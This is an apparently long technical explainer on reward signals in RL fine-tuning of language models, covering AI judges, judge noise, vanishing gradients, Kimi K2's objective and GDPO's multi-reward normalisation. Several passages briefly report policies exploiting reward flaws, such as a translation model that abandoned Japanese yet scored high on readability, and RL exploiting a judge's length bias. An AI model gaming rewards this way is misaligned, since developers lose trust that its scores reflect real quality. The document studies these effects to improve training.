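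To check their measure, they added random noise to the 1% of weights that B dominated most. The largest amount of noise raised B's error by 175% and A's by only 3%.

Their remedy, AdaTask, keeps a separate $m$ and $v$ for each task and adds the resulting steps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\left(\frac{m_r}{\sqrt{v_r}+\epsilon}+\frac{m_\ell}{\sqrt{v_\ell}+\epsilon}\right).$$

They report that this significantly improved the weaker tasks on vision and recommendation data. The experiment with artificial tasks varied gradient scale more than noise, but both enter $v$ in the same way. None of these tests used a language model, so we can only infer how much shared statistics slowed either term in InstructGPT.

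In the one-weight example, separate statistics would let the likelihood term contribute 0.71 and the reward term 0.10. But $\lambda$ would then have almost no effect, since Adam cancels any constant that multiplies all of one term's gradients. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes this point, and its experiments instead scale the learning rate of each task's own optimiser. It mentions a shared optimiser with scaled gradients only as a possible alternative, which InstructGPT later used. Separate optimisers also double the memory for Adam's averages.

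Separate statistics also change where training stops. Suppose the mean reward gradient is 0.1 and the mean weighted likelihood gradient is −0.1, with the same standard deviations as before. The gradients cancel, so the stated objective is at a stationary point for this model weight, and Adam with shared statistics takes an average step of zero. With separate statistics, the reward step is 0.10 and the likelihood step is −0.71, so the weight keeps moving in the direction of the likelihood term, whose gradient is less noisy.

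## AI judges as the reward, from Constitutional AI to Kimi K2

InstructGPT's reward model was trained on human comparisons of responses. A language model can make these comparisons instead, or rate each response on a scale. Training code must then convert its judgement into a number, and the choice of conversion affects both the noise in the reward gradient and the size of that gradient relative to the gradient of a likelihood term.

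### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used AI comparisons to make an assistant less harmful and human comparisons to make it more helpful. For each of 182,831 prompts, a model wrote two responses. A second language model, called the feedback model, received the conversation, both responses and one of 16 written principles, and was asked which response, (A) or (B), was less harmful. The code read the probabilities of the two options, rather than a written answer, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

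If (A) gets 70%, the comparison's soft label is 0.7, whereas a hard label would be 1. A reward model trained on comparisons, called a preference model, learned to predict these labels, and RL used its scores as the reward.

The labels also set the scale of the reward. In the usual loss for such models, the predicted probability that A beats B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. For a soft label $q$, the loss is lowest when

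$$r_A-r_B=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With a label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.85, and with a label of 0.99, when they differ by 4.6. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options it gave 70% were right about 70% of the time.

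This calibration disappeared when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the model then gave a probability close to 0 or 1, even when another sample of reasoning might have named the other option. Suppose 70% of reasoning samples favour A. A single sample then gives A a label near 1 with probability 0.7 and near 0 otherwise. The label still averages about 0.7, but it has a variance of about 0.21.

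Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60% instead of sampling the reasoning several times, which would have recovered the soft label but required more computation. Without clamping, RL led to more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further.

In the example, clamping reduces the variance of the label from 0.21 to 0.0084, but it also biases the label towards a tie by moving its average from 0.7 to 0.54. It also shrinks the reward, because a label of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.41 between the rewards of the two responses. Shrinking the reward while keeping the KL coefficient $\beta$ fixed has the same effect as raising $\beta$. Clamping may also have reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, since one preference model learned from both kinds of comparison and only the AI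 labels needed clamping. The experiments do not separate these effects.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the reasoning step made the model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Too much training produced harsh replies and stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The cause was probably a systematic error in the preference model, because noisy labels would not push responses in one consistent direction.

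### Ratings as a direct reward

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained small PaLM 2 models with a reward model that had learned from either AI or human labels, and asked people to judge the results. The AI labels came from a much larger PaLM 2 model and, they estimated, cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

| Task and measure | Supervised baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
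|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI labels on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. The difference in harmlessness was.

Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model. In their direct version of RLAIF, the judge rates a single response from 1 to 10, and the code reads the probability $P(i|y,x)$ of each rating $i$. The score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities:

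$$s(y|x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}i\,P(i|y,x).$$

The code rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the policy's reward. Training used REINFORCE with a baseline from a value model.

For summaries, people preferred the direct version to the supervised baseline 74% of the time. They preferred a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge to that baseline 68% of the time, and they chose the direct version over this policy in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because training a reward model on a judge's labels may lose information, and because the reward model becomes out of date as the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. In helpful dialogue, the direct version beat the baseline 66% of the time even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

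### Noise from responses and noise from the judge

Let $r(y)$ be the average score a judge would give response $y$ over many calls, and let one call differ from it by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma_J^2(y)$. With $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ and a baseline $b$, the variance of the gradient estimate for one prompt is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\mathrm{Var}\big((r-b)\,s\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_J^2(y)\,\|s\|^2\big].$$

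The first part comes from sampling responses and the second from the judge. A fixed baseline changes only the first part.

Suppose a judge gives ratings of 6 and 8 a probability of one half each. If the code uses the probability-weighted average as the score, the score is 7 on every call. If it samples a rating instead, the score is 6 or 8, with the same average but a variance of 1.

If the policy in the two-response example chooses A and B equally often, and their average ratings are 7 and 6, the true gradient is 0.25. A baseline of 6.5 removes the noise from sampling responses, because both responses then give 0.25. If the judge's ratings have a variance of 1, the second part of the variance is $1\times0.5^2=0.25$. The standard deviation is then 0.5, twice the true gradient, and all of it comes from the judge. Averaging four judge calls would halve the standard deviation.

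Further calls use time that could go to generating responses. Let $V_s$ and $V_J$ be the two parts of the variance with one call, and let a response cost $c_g$ and a judge call $c_J$. For a fixed budget, the best number of calls per response is

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{V_J}{V_s}\cdot\frac{c_g}{c_J}}.$$

If the two parts of the variance are equal and generating a response takes four times as much compute as a judge call, two calls per response are best. Repeated judging is more worthwhile when responses contain long reasoning, and less worthwhile when the judge is large and reasons at length.

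The weighted average needs only one call, but it removes only the noise from choosing the rating token. If the judge reasons first, most of the noise may come from the reasoning, as it did in Constitutional AI. Averaging over several samples of reasoning reduces that noise too, but doesn't necessarily improve the judgement. When Lee and colleagues tried it, agreement with human preferences fell. Sampled reasoning may be worse on average than the judge's most probable reasoning, in which case averaging reduces the noise but still gives a worse judgement.

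*Learning to Present* (2026), a paper on RL for making slides, proposes storing each judge score and reusing it whenever an identical response appears. This makes the reward consistent, but it also turns random noise into a fixed error, since a response that received an 8 by chance keeps it. Long responses also rarely recur word for word, so their stored scores are seldom reused.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

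Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that this was especially common in small judges, so they ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two results. If a judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.65. Averaging removes the bias completely only if the bias raises A's probability in one order by as much as it lowers it in the other.

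Swapping the order of two answers does not remove a judge's preference for the longer one. If a judge overrates a response by 0.5 on average and its ratings have a variance of 1, averaging $n$ independent calls gives a mean squared error of $0.25+1/n$. The error falls from 1.25 with one call to 0.26 with a hundred, and nearly all of the remaining error is bias. RL can exploit that bias more reliably because the reward is less noisy.

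Using several judges can help where their biases differ. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests judges on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about whether sources are relevant and support the claims that cite them. Where the judges disagreed, no single judge reliably matched the human decision. The paper treats disagreement between judges as reward noise and recommends choosing judges that agree or combining those that don't. But two perfectly consistent judges can disagree on every decision because their biases differ, and high agreement may only mean that judges share a bias.

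A less accurate judge does not always produce a much worse policy. When Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 judges on summaries, the large one agreed with people on 78.0% of comparisons and the smallest on 62.7%. Policies trained with their labels beat the baseline 71% and 68% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap may have been so small because a reward model trained on thousands of labels can average out errors unrelated to the content of the responses. In a separate test of two policies, the one trained on labels closer to human preferences was significantly better.

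### Responses with nearly equal scores

A judge with no noise can still leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. Subtracting the policy's average reward on a prompt, $\bar r_x$, does not change the expected gradient, so the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r_x)\,s]$. If nearly every response scores close to the average, the factor $r-\bar r_x$ is nearly always small. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound:

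$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r_x)\,s]\big\|\le\sigma_r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related bound for rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\bar r_x\|\le6L\gamma\,\sigma_r^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response and $\gamma$ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's logits to its weights. The bound does not depend on whether the rewards are high or low, so the gradient is as small when all the likely responses are equally bad as when they are all perfect. PPO has the same problem at the start of each round of updates, when the policy still equals the one that generated the responses.

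When a prompt's rewards have little spread, its expected gradient is small, so drawing more samples does not help. Adam doesn't help either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and these prompts still contribute little compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, to see how common the problem is. In three of the datasets, the responses to many prompts all received almost the same reward, even though the average reward was poor. RL barely improved the responses to these prompts. Raising the learning rate, sampling at a higher temperature (which makes the output more varied) and rewarding entropy were not enough to fix this. A short stage of supervised training before RL worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let RL reach 96% of the reward it achieved after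 supervised training on all of them.

On prompts where better responses are too rare to sample, the likelihood term in a mixed objective can supply almost the whole update. It can also restore the reward gradient by making those responses common enough to sample.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to the choice of reward model in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers usually evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives 0.51 to the better of two responses and 0.50 to the worse has perfect accuracy on that pair, but if those are the only possible responses, the reward gradient is thirty times smaller than with scores of 0.8 and 0.5.

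Multiplying the scores by thirty would fix this case, but it would not help if the scorer separates only responses that the policy almost never produces, because those large differences rarely enter the gradient. The same scorer can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another. For example, a judge that can tell poor answers from average ones may give all of a stronger policy's answers the same rating.

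Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is bounded below by a quantity proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises this bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison of reward models uses a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model could beat training on the true reward if the model's scores for the policy's responses varied more.

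Reward variance in these results is the spread of scores between different responses, not the variance of the gradient estimate or the noise in the judge's scores. A judge that rates every response 6 or 8 at random produces a wide spread of observed scores, but the expected gradient is still zero.

### Judge noise after normalisation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also changes how much the judge's noise matters on different prompts. If the average scores of a prompt's responses have standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and the noise in a single judge call has standard deviation $\sigma_J$, the scores in a large group have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_J^2}$. The table shows how much the differences between responses and the judge's noise each typically contribute to the normalised advantage.

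| True spread $\sigma_r$ | Judge noise $\sigma_J$ | Contribution of true differences | Contribution of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The noise would contribute 0.1 on every prompt without the division, but the division makes it contribute ten times as much where the responses are equally good as where they differ widely. The division also enlarges the true differences on prompts with little spread, which partly offsets the vanishing gradient, but it does not improve the ratio of true differences to noise on any prompt.

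*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers rewards that combine a judge's score with whether a plan works when another program carries it out. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the responses are ranked only by their chance of success after GRPO's normalisation. The paper extends this result approximately to nearly constant scores. The approximation fails if every response in the group has the same chance of success, because then only the tiny differences between the judge's scores remain.

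Several papers from 2026 propose ways to measure the problem. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models, defines judge noise as the variance between repeated scores of the same response and compares it with the spread in scores between responses to a fixed set of prompts. It separately checks whether differences in the judge's scores match differences in quality as rated by subject experts, which repeated scoring cannot show. If each response is scored only once, the spread between responses includes judge noise. For example, an observed variance of 0.04 with judge noise of 0.03 leaves 0.01 for true differences.

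Rewording can reveal noise in a judge's scores that repeated calls miss. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) studies judges that must weigh the interests of several people, and estimates noise from scores under variants with the same meaning. It divides the noise into errors in estimating how much each person benefits, drift in the weight given to each person, and a remainder. Drift in the weights makes scores noisier for contentious responses. Suppose a response is worth 9 to one person and 3 to another. With equal weights it scores 6, and changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 changes the score by 0.6. If the response were worth 6 to both people, the same drift would not change the score.

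*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ways of prompting a judge by how often the judge's scores tie and by the performance of small Qwen models trained with GRPO. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that receive the same score. In a group with six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. A low rate means that the judge distinguishes more pairs, but random noise also breaks ties, so the rate is informative only alongside a measure of stability, which the paper also includes. A group with many ties can still produce a strong update. In this example, GRPO gives the response that scored 0 an advantage of −2.56 and each of the six tied responses 0.47.

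*Learning to Present* treats learning as unreliable when the variance of the noise exceeds the variance of the true rewards. This is a rule of thumb, since noise with mean zero still averages out over enough prompts. The paper's slide-making reward has six components. Those scored by a language model have noise of about 0.10, and mixing in three nearly deterministic components reduces the noise of the total to about 0.03. But mixing shrinks the real differences in the judge's scores along with the noise, so it does not make the judged qualities easier to learn.

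### The rewards in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a training run that combines AI judgement, verifiable rewards and a likelihood loss. K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its RL stage trains on all the task types together.

Mathematics, logic and programming tasks mostly have verifiable rewards. For mathematics, science and logic, the team kept only problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the fine-tuned model solved them. This removes many prompts on which all the rewards would be equal.

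For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judges its own responses. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and K2, acting as critic, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics express general values for the assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Certain rubrics can be mandatory, and the critic may weigh the rest against its own judgement.

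In its description of this stage, the team does not explain how it converts the comparisons into the number $r$. One natural choice is the fraction of comparisons that a response wins. With eight responses and a consistent critic, these fractions run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7 and have a standard deviation of 0.33, however small the differences in quality. Like division by the group's standard deviation, this would prevent the gradient from vanishing when responses are nearly equal. If the critic chose at random in every comparison, the standard deviation would typically be 0.19, so the update would be smaller than with a consistent ranking but would not vanish. GRPO would rescale both to the same size.

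The critic first learns to judge responses from preference datasets during supervised training. In the RL stage, the team keeps updating it on the policy's responses to verifiable tasks, where a rule determines which responses are right. The team intends these updates to improve the critic's judgments on subjective tasks too, and to keep the critic up to date as the policy changes.

These updates can correct only errors that show up on verifiable tasks. They might stop a critic from favouring confident but wrong answers, but tasks such as arithmetic provide little evidence about whether a poem is good. The updates also change the reward during training, so average rewards from different stages are not directly comparable. Responses within a group can still be compared fairly if the same version of the critic judges all of them.

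### The policy objective and the PTX loss in Kimi K2

For each prompt, K2 samples $G$ responses from the previous policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Write $A_i=r_i-\bar r$ for a response's advantage over the group mean, and $\ell_i=\log(\pi_\theta(y_i|x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x))$ for the change in its log-probability. The loss, which training minimises, is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i(A_i-\tau\ell_i)^2\Big].$$

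For each response, the squared error is zero when $\ell_i=A_i/\tau$. With $\tau=0.25$, a response with an advantage of 0.5 has a target of $e^2$, or 7.4, times its old probability. Expanding the square shows how this relates to the methods in earlier sections:

$$(A_i-\tau\ell_i)^2=A_i^2+2\tau\Big(-A_i\ell_i+\tau\cdot\tfrac12\ell_i^2\Big).$$

The first term does not depend on the weights. The second, $-A_i\ell_i$, gives the score-function gradient with the group mean as its baseline. The last contains $\tfrac12\ell_i^2$, which is the $k_2$ estimate of the KL divergence from the previous policy. On fresh samples, the gradient of this estimate is exactly the reverse-KL gradient. Kimi K2 therefore uses a policy gradient with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

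The penalty is measured against the previous policy, which changes during training, so it doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. In the objective the Kimi Team describes, only the likelihood loss ties the policy to anything fixed.

That loss has the same form as InstructGPT's PTX loss, but it uses high-quality samples that the Kimi Team selected by hand. They included it to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. They say it substantially improves generalisation across domains.

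The description of the RL stage omits the PTX loss's coefficient, the amount of data and any comparison with a run without the loss, so readers cannot check how large that improvement is. It also omits the value of $\tau$, which affects the balance between the two terms. At the start of an update, when every $\ell_i$ is zero, the reward gradient is $2\tau$ times the ordinary policy gradient. Halving $\tau$ would therefore double the relative weight of the PTX loss at that point, even with its coefficient unchanged.

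If the selected samples resemble the data from supervised training, the average PTX gradient should start near zero, as in InstructGPT. If the samples are new to the policy, the PTX gradient competes with the reward objective from the first step.

K2's optimiser, Muon, further complicates the balance between the reward and likelihood terms. For each matrix of weights, Muon sums gradients into a momentum matrix and then makes that matrix's singular values roughly equal. The singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the reward term contributes 5 in one direction and the likelihood term 0.1 in a completely separate one, Muon changes the weights by about the same amount in both, and multiplying the likelihood coefficient by ten would hardly matter. If both terms act along the same direction, Muon keeps the sign of their sum, so the coefficient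 can determine which way the weights move. Muon also enlarges weak directions that contain only noise. How much this affected K2 depends on how far the two gradients overlapped, which the Kimi Team does not report in its account of the RL stage.

K2's sampling temperature and length penalty also affect the spread of rewards. The temperature starts high and falls later in training, so the critic has more varied responses to compare at first. The penalty applies to responses that exceed a token budget, so two equally good answers can receive different rewards because of their length.

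### Changes in Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor that replaces the squared loss. With $\rho$ for a token's probability ratio and $N$ for the number of generated tokens in the batch, it maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{tokens}}\Big[\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\alpha,\beta)\,(r-\bar r)-\tau(\log\rho)^2\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are clipping limits. Tokens outside the limits contribute no reward gradient, whether their advantage is positive or negative. The developers found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. The reward gradient no longer contains the factor $2\tau$, so a PTX coefficient tuned for K2 would give a different balance here.

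K2.5 extends AI judgement from conversation to coding, search and the production of documents and other artefacts. Its judges, called generative reward models, give fine-grained evaluations in addition to verifiable rewards. The developers use several alternative rubrics to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them.

The description of K2.5's RL algorithm does not mention a PTX loss. Its absence from the formula is weak evidence that the developers dropped it, because K2's formula also omits it, although the accompanying text mentions it. If they did drop it, the penalty on $\log\rho$ would not replace it, since that penalty measures change only from the policy that generated the latest responses. Moonshot AI has since released a larger model, which *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as having 2.8 trillion parameters and again using RL after pretraining.

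## GDPO: several reward scores on one scale

A rubric-based judge often returns several scores for one response, such as quality and conciseness. Developers may add rule-based rewards for a correct answer, the right format or a short response. The simplest way to combine all these scores is to give GRPO their weighted sum. But a score's influence on the sum depends on how much it varies between responses as well as on its weight.

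Suppose that within a group, a quality score has a standard deviation of 2, a format score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4+0.04}=2.01$. After GRPO divides by this number, differences in quality typically contribute 1.00 to the advantage and differences in format contribute 0.10. Tripling the weight of the format score raises its contribution to only 0.29.

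In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show this effect in Llama-3.2-3B, which they trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score, but the model stopped writing Japanese. One output only reworded the English sentence in English, yet it scored 0.99 for readability. On a standard test set, an AI judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with each reward normalised separately.

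### How GDPO combines the rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, studied the same problem at NVIDIA. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with weights, and then normalises over the whole batch $B$:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_B(A)}{\mathrm{std}_B(A)}.$$

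Here $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward of response $i$, and $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. MO-GRPO is the same calculation without the batch step. Since the weights apply after the first normalisation, multiplying a reward by ten does not change the result.

The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The sum of $n$ uncorrelated normalised rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so without this step, advantages from four rewards would be twice as large as from one. Liu and colleagues found that runs without the batch step occasionally failed to converge.

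The GDPO paper's main example has two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. The table gives the advantage of the better response. The worse response has the same advantage with a minus sign.

| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

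(These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$. The formula given earlier divides by $G$, and would turn 0.71 into 1 and 1.41 into 2.)

GRPO treats a response that earns both rewards like one that earns only one, and GDPO doesn't. The GDPO paper's arithmetic for this case is correct, but another of its examples is wrong. It claims that three responses with equal totals of 1 can get nonzero advantages if the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every response. Two binary rewards with a constant total always cancel after normalisation. Three rewards may not cancel, for example when four responses have rewards (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). GDPO then gives the first two responses −0.13 and the others 0.13, because it favours whichever reward is rarer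 in the group.

It is debatable whether that last distinction is worth having. Within a group, GRPO always gives different advantages to responses with different totals, but its division removes information about how large the gap is compared with gaps in other groups. Responses with the same total become indistinguishable earlier, when the code adds the rewards, and if the weights reflect what the developers want, those responses are equally good.

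### Results on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call tools, using 4,000 examples, a format reward of 0 or 1, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They ran each method five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. With 1.5 billion parameters, the GDPO models had an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the correct format in 80.7% of outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO led by 1.7 percentage points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

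They also trained the smaller model with GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which restores the difference between the first two rows of the table. Accuracy was 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the correct format. One possible reason is that when only the format varies within a group, GRPO's division enlarges that small difference to the same scale as differences in other groups. Without the division, groups in which correctness varies dominate the batch.

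The mathematics runs used two rewards, each 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME 2024 problems. "Too long" means over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Before RL: correct / too long (%) | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
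| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO shortened responses with less loss of accuracy than GRPO, but neither method made the models more accurate on these problems. The smallest model was more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO on each of four easier sets, while the results for the other two models were mixed. The smallest model's correctness reward also began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

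The coding experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short programs that passed every test. GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO on four test sets. When a third reward was added for code that ran without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four test sets.

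### Changing the weights and making one reward conditional

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to favour correctness in DeepSeek-R1-7B by lowering the weight of the length reward, and then by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The original model answered 68.0% of problems correctly and exceeded the length limit 54.2% of the time.

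| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: correct / too long (%) | GDPO: correct / too long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 1 | 68.3 / 0.9 | 68.8 / 0.2 |
| For any short response | 0.25 | 68.8 / 2.1 | 69.3 / 1.6 |
| Only if correct | 1 | 68.3 / 10.7 | 70.4 / 4.9 |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 70.6 / 20.2 | 71.2 / 13.8 |

Cutting the weight to a quarter barely mattered when any short response earned the reward, and weights of 0.5 and 0.75 had no consistent effect. With GRPO, part of the reason is that the division cancels the weight when all the responses in a group are correct, as it cancels $\beta$ when the KL penalty is in the reward. For GDPO, which keeps the weight in such groups, the more likely explanation is the one Liu and colleagues give, that the length limit is much easier to satisfy.

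Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a larger effect than changing its weight. Once the reward was conditional, lowering its weight led steadily to more overlong responses. The conditional reward also puts extra weight on correctness, since wrong answers can't earn it, and this may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

### Later comparisons with GRPO

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had mixed results with GDPO in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*. They confirmed its advantage in tool calling, where it beat GRPO by 1.9 and 1.1 points with the two Qwen2.5 models. But in mathematics, GRPO was 0.8 to 1.4 points more accurate after 50 steps on all three models they trained, though its responses exceeded the length limit more often. Fifty steps is too early to reveal a late decline like the one in the NVIDIA runs.

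Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four coding models with seven rewards. GRPO and GDPO had average pass rates within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher for the largest.

*Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalising two rewards separately before adding them with normalising their sum, and keeps everything else the same. Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked at 73.0% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark with separate normalisation and at 69.4% without it. The advantages had a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases, so at least in this model the gain did not come from larger updates.

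### Small spreads and unequal importance

GRPO divides every score by the spread of the total, so a nearly constant score stays small as long as another score varies. GDPO removes this protection. Take four responses whose first score is nearly constant and differs only by noise, while the second score picks out the first response as better:

| Response | First score | Second score | Sum | GDPO before the batch step |
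|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.58 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns the noise of 0.05 into 1.41, almost as much as the 1.73 that the first response gets for its real advantage. GDPO therefore ranks the second response highest. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a general lower bound on the variance of the gradient estimate for a single normalised reward, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

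An exactly constant score does no harm, because its deviations are zero and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, as Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) note in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. Rule-based scores of 0 or 1 are also safer than graded ones, because any two of them are either equal or differ by a full point.

Even without noise, normalising rewards to the same spread does not make them equally important. In a group of 16 where one response is too long and half are correct, the overlong response gets a normalised length reward of −3.75, while each wrong answer gets a normalised correctness reward of −0.97. The penalty for excess length is therefore almost four times the penalty for being wrong, although both rewards have the same weight.

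Adding minor rewards also dilutes the main one. With five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, correctness contributes only $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, to the advantage after the batch step. In its training logs, *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the failure of a GDPO run with five rewards to this dilution. None of the run's four variants beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one number and made the minor ones depend on correctness. One variant ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO itself, but they are consistent with the NVIDIA results with a conditional length reward.

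### Stage-aware weighting

SAW, short for stage-aware dynamic weighting, is one response to the problem of nearly constant scores. It measures how much each score varies over the whole batch relative to its mean, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$w_k=n\,\frac{c_k}{\sum_l c_l},\qquad c_k=\frac{\mathrm{std}_B(r_k)}{\mathrm{mean}_B(r_k)}.$$

If quality has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, $c$ is 0.05. If conciseness has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, $c$ is 0.2. The weights are then 0.4 and 1.6. As the model masters a skill, the score for that skill usually becomes high and uniform, so its weight falls.

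He and colleagues tested SAW with both GRPO and GDPO. In tool calling, it raised the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by 0.1 to 1.0 points. GDPO without SAW was less accurate than GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, at 35.6% against 36.3%. In summarisation, a Gemini model scored quality and conciseness out of 10 each. SAW raised the total from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. That model also supplied the training rewards, so these scores can't show whether people would prefer the summaries. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step.

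The weights depend on where a scale starts, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a judge's scores have a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, $c$ is 0.12. Subtracting 7 from every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises $c$ to 0.67. The formula also doesn't separate noise from real differences, so a judge that scores at random gets a high weight. The experiments used only two rewards at a time.

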